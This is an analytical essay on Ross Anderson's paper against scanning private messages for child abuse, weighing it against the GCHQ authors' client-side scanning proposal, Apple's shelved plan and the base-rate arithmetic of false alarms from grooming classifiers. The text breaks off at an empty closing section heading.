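# Ross Anderson's "Chat Control or Child Protection?" and the case against scanning private messages for child abuse

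## The GCHQ proposal and Anderson's reply

*Chat Control or Child Protection?* is a 19-page paper, published in October 2022 by the security engineer Ross Anderson, about software that would search people's private messages for signs of child sexual abuse. It replies to Levy and Robinson's *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), in which two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that phones could probably do this safely. Anderson's technical objection was that programs that judge what a message means make too many mistakes to run on a whole population's conversations. His strategic objection, which he thought went deeper, was that the agencies had started from their own needs, when policy should start from children at risk of violence.

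Anderson was professor of security engineering at Cambridge and Edinburgh and had worked in aviation and banking before his doctorate, according to his colleague Beresford's obituary for the Cambridge department (2024). According to net.wars' *RIP Ross J. Anderson* (2024), he founded the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British digital-rights group, and wrote the classic textbook *Security Engineering*. He died in March 2024, aged 67.

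### Two ways of looking at a message

End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp uses, scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. A service can check the pictures and text passing through its servers only if it doesn't use this encryption. Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's own phone or computer, where the message is readable just before encryption or just after decryption.

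The check can work by hash matching or by a classifier, and most of the dispute depends on which one a proposal uses. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of an image (a "hash") and compares it with a list of fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations have already confirmed as illegal. The fingerprints in common use are "perceptual", meaning that a resized or re-encoded copy still produces the same or a very similar fingerprint. The company needs only the list, so it never has to possess the pictures, which would be a crime. Hash matching can find copies of known images but not new images.

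A classifier is a machine-learning program trained on examples to estimate the probability that new content belongs to a category. It might estimate whether an unfamiliar photograph shows abuse, or whether a conversation looks like grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child in order to abuse the child sexually. There is no confirmed original to compare the content with. Levy and Robinson themselves wrote that such techniques "will always produce significant false positives", meaning innocent items wrongly flagged. Any software that looks for grooming in text has to be a classifier, because there is no list of known originals for conversations.

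On services that can still read their users' content, people review a flag of either sort in several stages. A moderator at the platform usually looks at the item first, though a few companies skip this step. If the moderator thinks it is illegal, US law requires an American company to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Staff there review the report, add any other information they hold and send it to the country where the activity seems to have begun. British cases go to the National Crime Agency (NCA), whose officers examine each one, set aside those that contain no abuse or too little information, and pass the rest to local police or the agency's own teams. The NCA keeps even the reports that lead to no further action, which worried Anderson because an old report can count against someone who later applies to work with children.

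End-to-end encryption removes most of this chain's inputs. Users can still report what they see, but the servers can no longer match images or read text.

### What Levy and Robinson proposed

Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps others defend their systems. Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, or codebreaking. Anderson called them the government's "head gamekeeper and head poacher". They stated repeatedly that their paper was not government policy, and said it was neither a design nor a set of demands on companies. They complained that the public debate had focused on a single scenario, offenders sending each other known images, and partly blamed governments for never having laid out the whole problem. Anderson welcomed their widening of the debate and thanked Levy, among others, for comments on his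 reply.

To show how varied the problem is, Levy and Robinson sorted online abuse into seven "harm archetypes":

- young people exchanging nude pictures of themselves by consent;
- viral sharing of an abuse image, mostly by people who are outraged or think it funny;
- offenders sharing images with one another;
- grooming;
- conversation between two offenders;
- conversation in groups of offenders;
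- live streaming of abuse to a paying viewer.

Levy and Robinson sorted the harms because they thought different harms need different tools. For teenagers who swap pictures by consent, they wanted education and no prosecution. For viral sharing, they described an example in which the company would keep matching known images in the public areas of its service, where it can still see what people post. It would also limit forwarding and group size, and software on the phone would recognise nude pictures of apparent minors and prompt the user to report them. With these measures in place, they thought, encrypted messages might not need to be matched against known images. This position is more modest than their critics tended to acknowledge.

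Levy and Robinson were sceptical of a popular alternative, suggested by some defenders of encryption, in which platforms would leave content alone and apply machine learning to metadata, the record of who contacts whom and when. They replied that such a system would give the police a probability with no evidence behind it, and that no judge should grant a warrant on that basis. They therefore continued to support content scanning, including client-side scanning. Overall, they found "no reason why client side scanning techniques cannot be implemented safely" in many situations, although more work was needed. That falls short of demonstrating a working system, and they said plainly that they had not carried out a full security analysis of any system.

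Their grooming example, set on an imaginary social media service with encrypted messages, comes closest to a design. A language model, here a classifier for text, runs on the child's phone. When it flags a conversation as possible grooming, the child, but not the other person, sees a warning and a suggestion to report the conversation. If the child agrees, the messages go to a human moderator at the platform, who can start the chain of reports described above. Otherwise, nothing leaves the phone.

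Other detectors in the example work in much the same way. Software that recognises nudity warns the child about a picture and again suggests a report. Another language model looks for threats and coercion. If it found any, the app would automatically end the conversation, though the child could reopen it. Even then, the app would send nothing to anyone unless the child chose to.

The exception is a match with a known illegal image, which makes the app automatically send the whole conversation to the moderators, end it, and tell the child why. Levy and Robinson thought this justified because a crime has very probably taken place and the child may soon be harmed. To limit what each party learns, they would have used multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing all the data. The platform would learn only that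 a certain account had sent a listed image, and the charities that keep the list would learn only which image it was.

In this example, classifiers are used only to advise the user, and only hash matching triggers a report. But elsewhere in the paper, Levy and Robinson suggested that an app might report without the user's approval when there was high confidence that a child was in imminent danger, for instance because an adult was making immediate plans to meet the child. A list of fingerprints could not detect such plans, so the app would need a classifier that read messages and forwarded them automatically.

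Anderson accepted that an alarm under the user's own control "might well be lawful" as far as privacy goes. His objection was practical. The alarm only helps if a child who presses the button can reach a moderator, and companies save money by making moderators hard to reach. He used the term mass surveillance for the compulsory version, in which a classifier passes people's messages to moderators whether they agree or not. He saw that version coming in the British and EU draft laws of the time. Much of his paper attacks it, so his criticism applies only partly to the example that Levy and Robinson worked through.

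They acknowledged a problem with the example themselves. Warning one teenager about another amounts to an accusation, and if the model is wrong, an innocent friend is accused. They had no solution and asked for more research.

### Apple's plan and "Bugs in our Pockets"

Before this exchange, in October 2021, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) had set out the general case against client-side scanning. Its 14 authors included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. They began with the boundary between what people share and what they keep to themselves. A scanner on a company's server can check only what users send or upload, whereas a scanner on a phone could search notes and photographs that their owner never meant to show anyone. Unlike antivirus software, which also inspects private files but does so on the owner's behalf,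 a scanner that reports to the authorities works against the owner.

Abelson and colleagues worried more about what else such a scanner could look for. Hash matching works the same way whatever the pictures show, so whoever controls the list could add photographs of a protest. The list has to stay secret because the images behind it are illegal to possess, so the phone's owner would have no way of knowing. For these reasons they classed client-side scanning as "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed" and wanted the law to treat it like wiretapping. They argued that even intact encryption cannot keep a message private if software has already searched it before it is encrypted.

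They could examine a real design, which Apple had announced in August 2021. iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to Apple's iCloud Photos storage service against a list of known abuse images. Under the design's elaborate safeguards, an image's fingerprint could enter the list only if child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing about an account until thirty pictures had matched. A second, secret hash function on its servers would then check those pictures again, and an employee would look at them before Apple sent any report.

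Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design but thought it a failure. The two-jurisdiction rule and the threshold of thirty were company policies, which Apple could change by choice or under government pressure. It had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data into data centres controlled by a state-owned company. Two friendly governments could also get around the two-jurisdiction rule by submitting the same unwelcome pictures. Within 48 hours of the code for Apple's fingerprinting function becoming public, anonymous programmers had produced innocent images that matched the fingerprints of other images.

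Apple postponed the launch and dropped the plan in December 2022. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said in a statement reported by Gizmodo. Its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, later gave fuller reasons. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), he cited new openings for data thieves, the danger of bulk surveillance, and the likelihood of demands to search other encrypted messaging systems. "Bugs in our Pockets" raises nearly the same objections. Neuenschwander's reasons concerned hash matching, the more precise of the two methods. Apple had not proposed to read anyone's messages for grooming.

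Levy and Robinson wrote after Apple had shelved its plan but before it abandoned it, and they took the criticisms seriously. To stop anyone from secretly adding other pictures to the list, they proposed that the world's child-protection charities agree on a single list and publish a cryptographic summary of it, a short value that changes if any entry changes. Software would tie each search to that value, so a search against an altered list would fail. Independent auditors would confirm that the list held only abuse images. At the time, the charities had no common list and there were legal obstacles to such an audit, but Levy and Robinson thought both problems would be fairly easy to solve.

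They argued that a chain of human review guards against false matches, whether accidental or deliberate. A platform's moderator, NCMEC and the national police agency each have to look at an item before an investigation begins. Even if NCMEC were corrupt and had planted a picture in the list, the platform's moderator would see that the flagged item was not child abuse.

The proposal about the list seems to me<br>

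a real improvement on Apple's design, because it would expose a secret addition. It would not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list, and Abelson and colleagues had warned that once scanners were everywhere the law would be the only protection left. Nor does the remedy carry over to a language model. Nobody can publish a list of the sentences that a classifier will flag. Levy and Robinson answered that experts can test such models, while Anderson asked who would choose the training data and how outsiders could check it. As for human review, he called it "simply wrong" to expect moderators to deal with a classifier's false alarms, mainly because neither the agencies nor the companies pay for the harm that those alarms do.

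Levy and Robinson left the proper evaluation to others, including REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harm and privacy that was assessing government-funded prototypes. In a later blog post, *Bugs still considered harmful*, Anderson reported that none of the five prototypes came close to meeting reasonable requirements for effectiveness and privacy, though he was not a neutral reader of the results. By his description, one prototype looked for known images, three detected nudity, and the fifth combined image scanning with a profanity filter. None was the grooming detector at the centre of Levy and Robinson's example, so the evaluation did not test that idea.

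### An investigator's list

Anderson's strategic claim begins with an objection to the seven archetypes. He argued that Levy and Robinson had drawn them up from the point of view of criminal and national-security investigators, and that this "introduces an unhealthy bias". Three of the seven concern offenders dealing with one another, and he remarked that hunting for such people is much like any other signals intelligence task. Starting from harm to children would mean asking who hurts them and where, and then what police and social workers could do about it. In most cases, those responsible are family members and people the child already knows. He also found that the archetypes largely omitted revenge porn, the spreading of a former partner's intimate pictures, although it is a common harm among teenagers.

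Levy and Robinson could fairly answer that they had said as much. They grouped the harms by technical characteristics, limited themselves to abuse with an online element, and referred readers elsewhere for a general account of child abuse. But this choice has consequences, which Alec Muffett, a security engineer who had worked on encryption for Facebook Messenger, noticed when the GCHQ paper came out. In *All Watched Over By Filters Of Loving Grace*, he found it odd to call abuse a "societal problem" and then ask only for technical solutions, without estimating what the same money might achieve if it paid for social workers. He overstated the point, since Levy and Robinson also recommended education and referrals to helplines. His criticism that the comparison is missing is fair, and it can't be made using seven categories sorted by what a messaging service can detect.

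## False alarms when software reads private messages

Anderson's technical objection starts from how rare grooming is. Almost all the messages a detector checks are innocent, so it can classify nearly all of them correctly and still raise mostly false alarms.

Three quantities determine how bad this gets. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the detector wrongly flags. Recall is the share of grooming messages that it catches, and the base rate is the share of all messages that are grooming. Together they give the precision, the share of flagged messages that really are grooming:

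*false alarms = false-positive rate × innocent messages*

*precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))*

The top of the fraction is the share of all traffic that the detector flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share it flags wrongly. When the base rate is very low, (1 − base rate) is practically 1, so the fraction is close to 1 only if the false-positive rate is small compared with the base rate. Even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand can be far too high.

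Anderson put the EU's traffic at 10 billion messages a day. If, hypothetically, one message in a million were part of grooming and the detector caught 90% of those, it would find 9,000 of the 10,000 grooming messages sent each day.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 billion | 9,000 | 0.0009% |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 9,000 | 0.09% |
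| 0.01% | 1 million | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 47% |

The one-in-a-million figure is invented but not absurd. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers companies that scan voluntarily, NCMEC made 106,069 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2024, or about 290 a day. At about 35 messages per report, that would be roughly 10,000 messages a day. Platforms surely miss a lot of grooming, so the true base rate may be higher. If it were ten times higher, precision at a 0.001% false-positive rate would rise from 8% to 47%.

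Anderson thought a filter would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. Even at the stricter rate, reviewers would receive 100,000 innocent messages a day. By his account, the NCA needs 200 staff to sort about that many reports in a year. At the same pace, Europe would need 73,000 people, although a moderator takes less time to glance at a message than a police agency takes to check a report.

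### The Commission's 10%

Anderson also accused the European Commission of miscalculating the number of false alarms. He wrote that an internal Commission paper assumed 10% false positives but calculated them as 10% of a million true positives, when they would be 10% of all the messages processed. That makes a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers.

Anderson's figure of a billion is right if the detector wrongly flags 10% of innocent messages. If instead 10% of its alerts are wrong, the Commission was right to start from the number of alerts, and its calculation was only slightly off, because a million correct alerts would come with about 111,000 wrong ones.

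The evidence favours the second reading, that the figure is a share of alerts. In their joint opinion of 2022, the EU's two data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, quoted the Commission's explanation that reviewers can exclude 12 of every 100 conversations flagged as possible grooming. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament who opposed the law, publicised an earlier leak in his press release *Leak on chat control*. The release also described the Commission as expecting one in ten flagged conversations to be harmless.

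Anderson's source was a September 2022 article on the German news site Netzpolitik. Its English translation, Patrick Breyer's *Chat control*, includes the full text of a leaked diplomatic cable about a July 2022 meeting. Neither the article nor the cable contains the 10% figure or the million figure. Anderson wrote of a document presented in June, so he may have meant a different paper, but his charge fails on the public evidence.

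The Commission's figure is still a poor guide to what would happen if every service had to scan, because precision depends on the base rate, which differs between services. In the example above, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in eight million to reach 88% precision, some 80 times lower than the rate Anderson called effective. A company that measures 88% is probably scanning a service where grooming is much more common, or has set its detector so cautiously that it catches far fewer than 90% of cases.

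Official descriptions have often failed to distinguish between these measures. A European Commission (2023) infographic gave an accuracy rate that "can reach 99.9%". If accuracy means the share of all judgements that are correct, a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9999% in the example. In its 2025 report, the Commission made a related mistake by treating 99% precision, which the American child-safety organisation Thorn says its classifier for abuse images can reach, as a 0.1% false-positive rate. At 90% recall, the two figures are equivalent only if about one scanned item in ten is abuse material. According to the same report, Microsoft identified 0.00027% of the items it processed as abuse material. If abuse material were that rare, a classifier with the same recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would be right in about one alert in 400.

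### Where the error rates come from

Anderson wrote that a classifier using text alone can seldom get its error rate much below 5–10%, which is his most quoted figure. He based it on his research group's experience with violent extremism, fraud and spam, not grooming, and he did not separate wrongly flagged messages from missed ones. He also reported that engineers at social media companies get better results by combining text with metadata, as Meta's grooming classifier does. The figure is therefore a reasonable warning about classifiers that use only text, but it does not measure the performance of the systems that companies run.

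The grooming study that Levy and Robinson cited also gives their case only weak support. In it, Patrick Brours and Halvor Kulsrud trained classifiers to raise an alarm while a conversation was still going on. By Anderson's account, the classifiers needed between 26 and 161 messages on average to do so. The training data came from adults. One set contrasted sexual conversations with ordinary ones, and in the other, adults played both the groomer and the child. The classifiers came to rely on words such as "sweetie". Anderson fairly concluded that nothing showed they would work on real traffic, though the study doesn't show that they would fail either.

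Anderson's argument was weaker when he cited Levy and Robinson against their own position. He read their section on why AI is "not the answer" as support for his doubts about filtering content. But according to their summary, the severe limits apply to AI "approaches that only use metadata", not to content filtering. He could have quoted their admission about false positives instead.

Levy and Robinson compared the error rates of two detection methods. They gave a rate of about one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash-matching tool. They gave 50% recall at 95% precision for a Facebook classifier that looks for abusive accounts, meaning that it finds half of those accounts and that one in 20 of the accounts it flags is not abusive. Anderson objected that the comparison was unfair, because PhotoDNA only has to recognise pictures already on its list. He thought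 it would be fairer to compare Facebook's classifier with the text scanning that Levy and Robinson themselves proposed.

The Facebook figures also show how a classifier's precision falls when its target is rarer. Levy and Robinson say that 5% of Facebook accounts are abusive in some way, and that orders of magnitude fewer are involved in child abuse. If the 95% precision holds at a base rate of 5%, the false-positive rate is about 0.14%. If the target becomes a hundred times rarer and nothing else changes, precision falls to about 15%.

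PhotoDNA's reported false-match rate comes from private tests in which nobody tried to fool the tool. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026) explains that independent researchers test on substitute collections because they cannot access the operational list. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, PhotoDNA would produce only about 200 false matches in 10 billion images.

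### What companies have measured since

The best newer evidence comes from voluntary scanning. This lapsed in the EU in April 2026 but, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, is back in force for unencrypted messages, with text analysis allowed. Yubo, a social app on which teenagers make new friends, told the European Commission that its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases software flagged in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Those figures cover grooming and new abuse images together. The Commission restated the 2024 figure as 87 confirmed cases of grooming for every 100 flagged.

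Yubo counted 3,742 cases of solicitation in the EU in 2024, so a 13% error rate would mean hundreds of wrong flags for the whole year, far fewer than Anderson predicted. The number is low because a company chooses its own threshold. No company would run a filter that flagged a tenth of all messages. It would raise the score needed for an alarm until its moderators could keep up, and accept that it missed more grooming. How much Yubo misses is unknown, and it did not report how many messages it scanned, so outsiders cannot work out its false-positive rate. The figures come from the company itself, as did those for the Microsoft tool that Anderson had complained about in 2022.

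Reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items flagged by Google's hash matching in 2024, or 0.54%. This is a share of alerts, while the one in 50 billion figure for PhotoDNA is a share of all images compared, so the two don't conflict. Meta's 0.12% includes only items it restored after users appealed, so it excludes wrongly accused users who never appealed.

Research results on grooming are much closer to Anderson's numbers. The Commission cited a 2025 review of machine-learning methods, by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, which found accuracy of up to 92%. If the remaining 8% error rate applied equally to innocent messages, 10 billion messages would produce 800 million false alarms. According to Internet Policy Review, image classifiers at the cybercrime unit of prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia wrongly flagged 5–7% of innocent items, including pictures of flowers. The classifiers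 were tested on material that police had already seized. The researchers had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for searching a suspect's hard drive but would produce far too many false alarms if applied to a whole population's messages.

Vera Wilde went further in her article, arguing that nobody can know beforehand how accurately software will detect previously unseen material. Her claim seems too strong for false alarms. Almost all ordinary messages are innocent, so a company can count false alarms by running the detector and checking what it flags. She is right about missed cases, because finding those would mean reading the messages the software didn't flag.

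Anderson was writing a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and language models have since become far better at following a conversation. His 5–10% figure is therefore dated, but the arithmetic still applies. For even half the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be no higher than about 0.9 in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the model on more than three million innocent messages without a false alarm. Those messages would have to resemble real ones, including teenagers' flirting and family jokes, in all the languages of the EU. The EDPB and EDPS complained that the published figures came with very little information about test conditions. Even a model that understood text perfectly would make some mistakes, because an uncle and a groomer can send the same message, such as one asking whether a child's parents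 are out.

Better models can make scanning useful where grooming is fairly common and a company can limit what it sends for review, but they don't yet justify a general order to scan everyone's messages.

### Scoring conversations and warning the child

Scoring whole conversations instead of single messages would produce fewer false alarms. If a detector judges each message with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. At an assumed 50 messages each, 10 billion messages make 200 million conversations, and judging each conversation once at the same 0.1% rate gives 200,000 false alarms instead of 10 million. However, precision doesn't improve unless the extra context also lowers the error rate, because grooming is just as rare among conversations as among messages. Waiting for context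 also delays detection, and after dozens of messages the child may already have sent a picture.

Scanning fewer messages can also improve precision. If software checked only children's conversations with adults they didn't know, and grooming were a hundred times more common there, precision would rise from 0.09% to 8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

If the alarm goes only to the child, as in most of Levy and Robinson's example, false alarms never reach moderators or police, and the main concern is how often each child sees one. A teenager who exchanges 100 messages a day would get a false warning every ten days at a 0.1% rate, and many teenagers would soon learn to ignore them. At 0.001% it would be one in nearly three years, which seems tolerable for a prompt that the child can dismiss. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to advise a child but far too inaccurate to justify reporting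 anyone. The automatic reports that Levy and Robinson suggested for imminent danger would still have the precision problem shown in the table.

### What human review catches

The three rounds of human review that Levy and Robinson relied on remove many reports. According to Levy and Robinson, the NCA received 102,842 industry reports in 2021 and sent on 20,038. Danish police received 10,918 in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, almost the same proportion. Not all the rest were software errors, since some British reports lacked the pictures and others concerned viral images or adult pornography. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, also listed holiday pictures of naked children and consensual sexting among the false positives that reach NCMEC (EDRi, 2023).

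The Commission's 2022 plan would have weakened the first round of review, the platform's own check. According to the leaked cable that Patrick Breyer published, the Commission told governments that providers would not carry out checks. A new EU Centre would look at the reports before they went to police. Levy and Robinson's defence of review therefore doesn't fully apply to the law Anderson was attacking.

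Anderson's main example of harm is a father whose toddler had swollen genitals. At a nurse's request, he took a photograph for the doctor, who prescribed antibiotics. His phone automatically uploaded the photograph to Google, whose software classified it as abuse, and Google suspended his accounts before the police had investigated. The police cleared him, but he did not get the accounts back. Anderson expected such cases to become common, since talking to a supposed victim costs a company money and blocking an account costs little. According to the European Commission, Google reinstated 19 accounts in the EU in 2024 after 216 appeals. The figures don't show how many of the other 197 users were innocent.

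His other example, Operation Ore, was the first large British wave of prosecutions over abuse images. By Anderson's account, it targeted many men whose only connection with the material was that fraudsters had used their credit cards to buy it. Courts wrongly convicted a number of them, and at least one innocent man killed himself. The errors came from investigators misidentifying who had paid for illegal material, rather than from a classifier misreading content.

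Much the same happened in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2024, when the state's specialist prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people named in the referrals had done nothing wrong, their head told Internet Policy Review. Strangers had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material, which automated detection then flagged. These cases don't show how often software misreads a picture, because the material was illegal and a moderator or NCMEC would have rightly confirmed it. Reviewers can spot a harmless picture planted to trigger a match, as Levy and Robinson expected, but a real abuse image doesn't show them that the account holder is innocent. The prosecutors did notice, but they had to read every referral first. Their office has thirteen prosecutors for this work, who completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

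## What Anderson said would protect children

Anderson doubted that even correct alarms did much for children. Levy and Robinson had given figures for Britain in 2021, when NCMEC received 29.4 million reports from around the world. The NCA passed on about a fifth of the reports that reached it, and British police arrested or interviewed under caution more than 6,500 people and "safeguarded" more than 8,700 children. Anderson gave the number of children as 8,500, apparently by mistake.

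It is hard to tell how much of this was due to scanning. Levy and Robinson called the arrests a consequence of industry reports in the body of their paper, but in the summary they linked them only to child abuse offences in general. They conceded that nobody could yet trace convictions to particular reports. A report can start an investigation, but it can also add evidence against someone already suspected or charged. "Safeguarded" is also a loose term. It can mean taking a child into care, which Anderson pointed out may be right or wrong, or acting against a foster carer or volunteer.

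### The estimate of 750 prosecutions

Levy and Robinson gave no number of prosecutions, so Anderson estimated 750, which he called "well under 3%" of the 27,233 British prosecutions for indecent-image offences in 2019. He didn't show his working, but he said in a footnote that about 12% of all investigations into child sexual abuse led to a charge, and 12% of 6,500 is 780.

That rate is probably too low for these cases. It covers every kind of child sexual abuse investigation, including those in which the police never find a suspect or have only a young child's account. The police had already found the 6,500 people, and in an image case the pictures are evidence. According to the National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*, British police arrested 252 people in one week of January 2026 and charged 118 of them, or 47%. The agency chose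 which week to publicise, so that rate may be higher than usual. At 47%, there would have been about 3,000 prosecutions in 2021.

The total of 27,233 is also probably a count of charges, of which one defendant can face several, while the 750 is a count of people. Anderson wrote that police arrested or interviewed several hundred men a month for image offences, a number that had stayed constant since 2015, and even 800 a month would be fewer than 10,000 a year. If defendants faced three charges each on average, there would be about 9,000 of them. Anderson's 750 would then be 8% of defendants, and 3,000 would be a third, but none of these percentages, including his, is reliable.

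### Who abuses children

Anderson argued more convincingly that scanning is misdirected, because most abusers are relatives or other people the child knows. His main evidence was a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection of 150 survivors whose abuse had been recorded and put online. For 87% of them, the abuse began before the age of 12. When a child had several abusers, the main one was a family member in 82% of cases. When there was only one, he was a relative half the time and otherwise typically a local person in a position of trust, such as a priest, doctor or teacher.

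The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages can't stand for all victims, or even for all victims of recorded abuse. Many respondents were probably describing childhoods before smartphones, so the survey would have missed newer kinds of blackmail. But every respondent had images online, and one might have expected most of the abusers in such a group to be strangers. The survey makes it hard to believe that pictures on the internet generally come from abuse that began online.

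Levy and Robinson used the Canadian centre's findings for a different purpose. Of the survivors who answered the question, 69% worried about being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse, and 30% said they had been. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have appeared in its submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Local police can arrest a father who takes such pictures, but finding the copies requires hash matching.

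The National Crime Agency now classes at least 42% of recorded child sexual abuse offences in England and Wales as "online-facilitated". This doesn't refute Anderson's claim that violence begun online by a stranger was a minority of cases, because abusers who already know the child also use phones to control their victims.

### Alice and Bob

To show how the law gets in the way of protecting children, Anderson imagined a couple, Alice and Bob, who are both 16 and attend the same school. Their relationship is lawful because the British age of consent is 16. They break up, and Bob makes an ambiguous remark about an intimate video of Alice. She replies angrily, and the next day the video is online, where her friends Carol, Dave and Eve comment on it. Anderson wrote that a girl in Alice's position is often so embarrassed that she changes schools, which may harm her exam results and her career.

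The video is illegal because the law on indecent images covers everyone under 18. Anderson described the offence as strict liability, meaning intent and motive are irrelevant. Alice therefore broke the Protection of Children Act 1978 when she filmed herself. The law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing an image but not for making one, and British courts tend to treat anyone who copies an image as having "made" a new one.

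This affects everyone Alice might turn to. If she or her mother tells the school, the teachers can't lawfully hold the video and may feel unable to act. If she tells the police, she confesses to an offence. Her friends also committed an offence if they possessed the video and didn't report it at once, and the NCA's permanent record could later bar them from working with children. If she complains to the platform, it will probably close the accounts involved. The school then loses the record of who sent the video to whom, which matters more to a head teacher than the video itself. Anderson concluded that it might be rational for Alice not to report Bob.

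Levy and Robinson were less worried, because British police can record such a case as "Outcome 21", meaning that further action would not be in the public interest. Police did so for 7,312 obscene-publication offences in the year to March 2021, most of them probably involving indecent images of children. Alice is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. But the local force decides, and Levy and Robinson thought Outcome 21 was unlikely to suit anyone who spread an image beyond the couple or a small group of friends. A 16-year-old deciding whether to report can't be sure how the police will treat her or her friends.

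Scanning would not have helped Alice before the video appeared. A new video's fingerprint isn't on any list, and it's hard to see how a classifier could reliably recognise Bob's remark as a threat. Once the video has appeared, she needs hash matching. British children can report a picture of themselves to Report Remove, a service of the children's charity NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to get abuse images removed from the internet. Platforms that scan can then block further copies. NCMEC runs a similar service, which received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025. Anderson wanted companies to take illegal material down and "keep it down", and it's difficult to see how they could keep it down without hash matching.

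### Anderson's remedies

For Britain, he proposed:

- reducing the number of families in poverty, for instance through higher child benefit;
- hiring more child social workers;
- using sex education, compulsory in schools since 2020, to teach children to recognise and resist predatory behaviour, and to teach boys like Bob the consequences of sharing a video;
- making family violence a higher priority for local police, and equipping them to investigate common crimes that involve technology;
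- making it easy for children to report abuse to a platform quickly, and fining companies heavily if they leave illegal material up;
- amending the 1978 Act so that image offences require intent or, failing that, giving teachers and social workers protection from prosecution like the IWF's, which rests on a letter from the Crown Prosecution Service.

The last proposal follows most directly from his evidence and would cost little. His case for the others is more general. Anderson linked neglect and violence to poverty, but he didn't estimate how much sexual abuse a rise in child benefit would prevent, or what it would cost. Muffett had criticised the GCHQ paper for not comparing scanning with social work, but Anderson's reply doesn't compare them either. He trusted local knowledge, and quoted an informant who had worked with a national police force and said that a tattooed man in a tuned car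 at the school gates was "up to no good", but such a rule would also produce false alarms.

Anderson made a similar argument about terrorism, because the British bill would also have let the authorities order companies to scan text for signs of radicalisation. He cited the writer Joan Smith, who studied terrorist murders in Europe since 2001 and some American mass shootings, and found that most of the killers had first committed a violent crime against a woman in their own family. He wrote that in a mosque with a fiery preacher, the police should watch the man who beat up his sister rather than the one who downloaded a bomb manual. Very few men who are violent at home go on to commit terrorist murders, so this way of finding terrorists has the same base-rate problem that he had raised against classifiers. But the police should act on violence at home anyway, so time spent on such a man is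 not wasted even if he would never have become a terrorist.

### Whether victims report

Fast reporting helps only children who report. Levy and Robinson expected reports only from victims who were mature enough to see the point of reporting and not "in the thrall of an offender". They wrote that relying on reports puts the burden on the most vulnerable. Anderson objected that they gave no evidence for this. He cited Wendy Walsh and Dafna Tener's study of sextortion, the crime of threatening to spread a victim's intimate pictures. By his account, half the victims of serious sextortion tried to tell the platform, and 89% tried to tell friends or family.

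These positions are compatible. A teenager who is being blackmailed knows that something is wrong, but a child who is being groomed may believe she has a boyfriend. Even among sextortion victims, half didn't try to tell the platform. Anderson's Canadian evidence is awkward for him here, because most of those survivors were under 12 when the abuse began, and the abuser was often a relative. A reporting button in an app would have helped few of them, and a grooming detector would have done little better, since an abuser who lives with a child doesn't need to send the child messages.

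Anderson cited INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, for the view that public reporting is the main way of finding new abuse material. Of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025, about 170,000 (0.8%) came from the public, including some 5,700 from victims. This share understates how much users report, because a complaint a user makes to a platform reaches NCMEC as a report from the company. Companies' reports also include many copies of the same pictures.

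Children do report when they have somewhere to go. Report Remove received 1,894 reports from British children in 2025, 66% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). Nobody knows how many other children stayed silent. In *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026), Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues develop Anderson's argument about children's agency. They argue that designers should treat children as legitimate users from the start instead of monitoring or excluding them. They offer principles and a research agenda, but do not test whether such designs reduce abuse.

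Child-protection bodies do not accept that one must choose between scanning and local services. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* points out that lists of known images exist only because someone first found and confirmed those images when they were new, partly with classifiers. On its policy page, NCMEC calls for an "all of the above" approach involving platforms, app stores and parents. Anderson distrusted both organisations' figures because the organisations depend on technology companies for income, and those companies have an incentive to report everything, however marginal.

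The child-protection bodies are largely right on the main point. A company's spending on scanning doesn't come out of a council's budget for social workers, and detection sometimes leads the police into a home where no teacher or doctor had noticed anything. Anderson accepted that this occasionally happened when a man who was abusing his stepchild also had images of other children. But officers who work through referrals can't spend those hours on family violence, and Anderson wrote that the police had acknowledged putting too much effort into images and too little into preventing abuse.

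### Is abuse that begins online growing?

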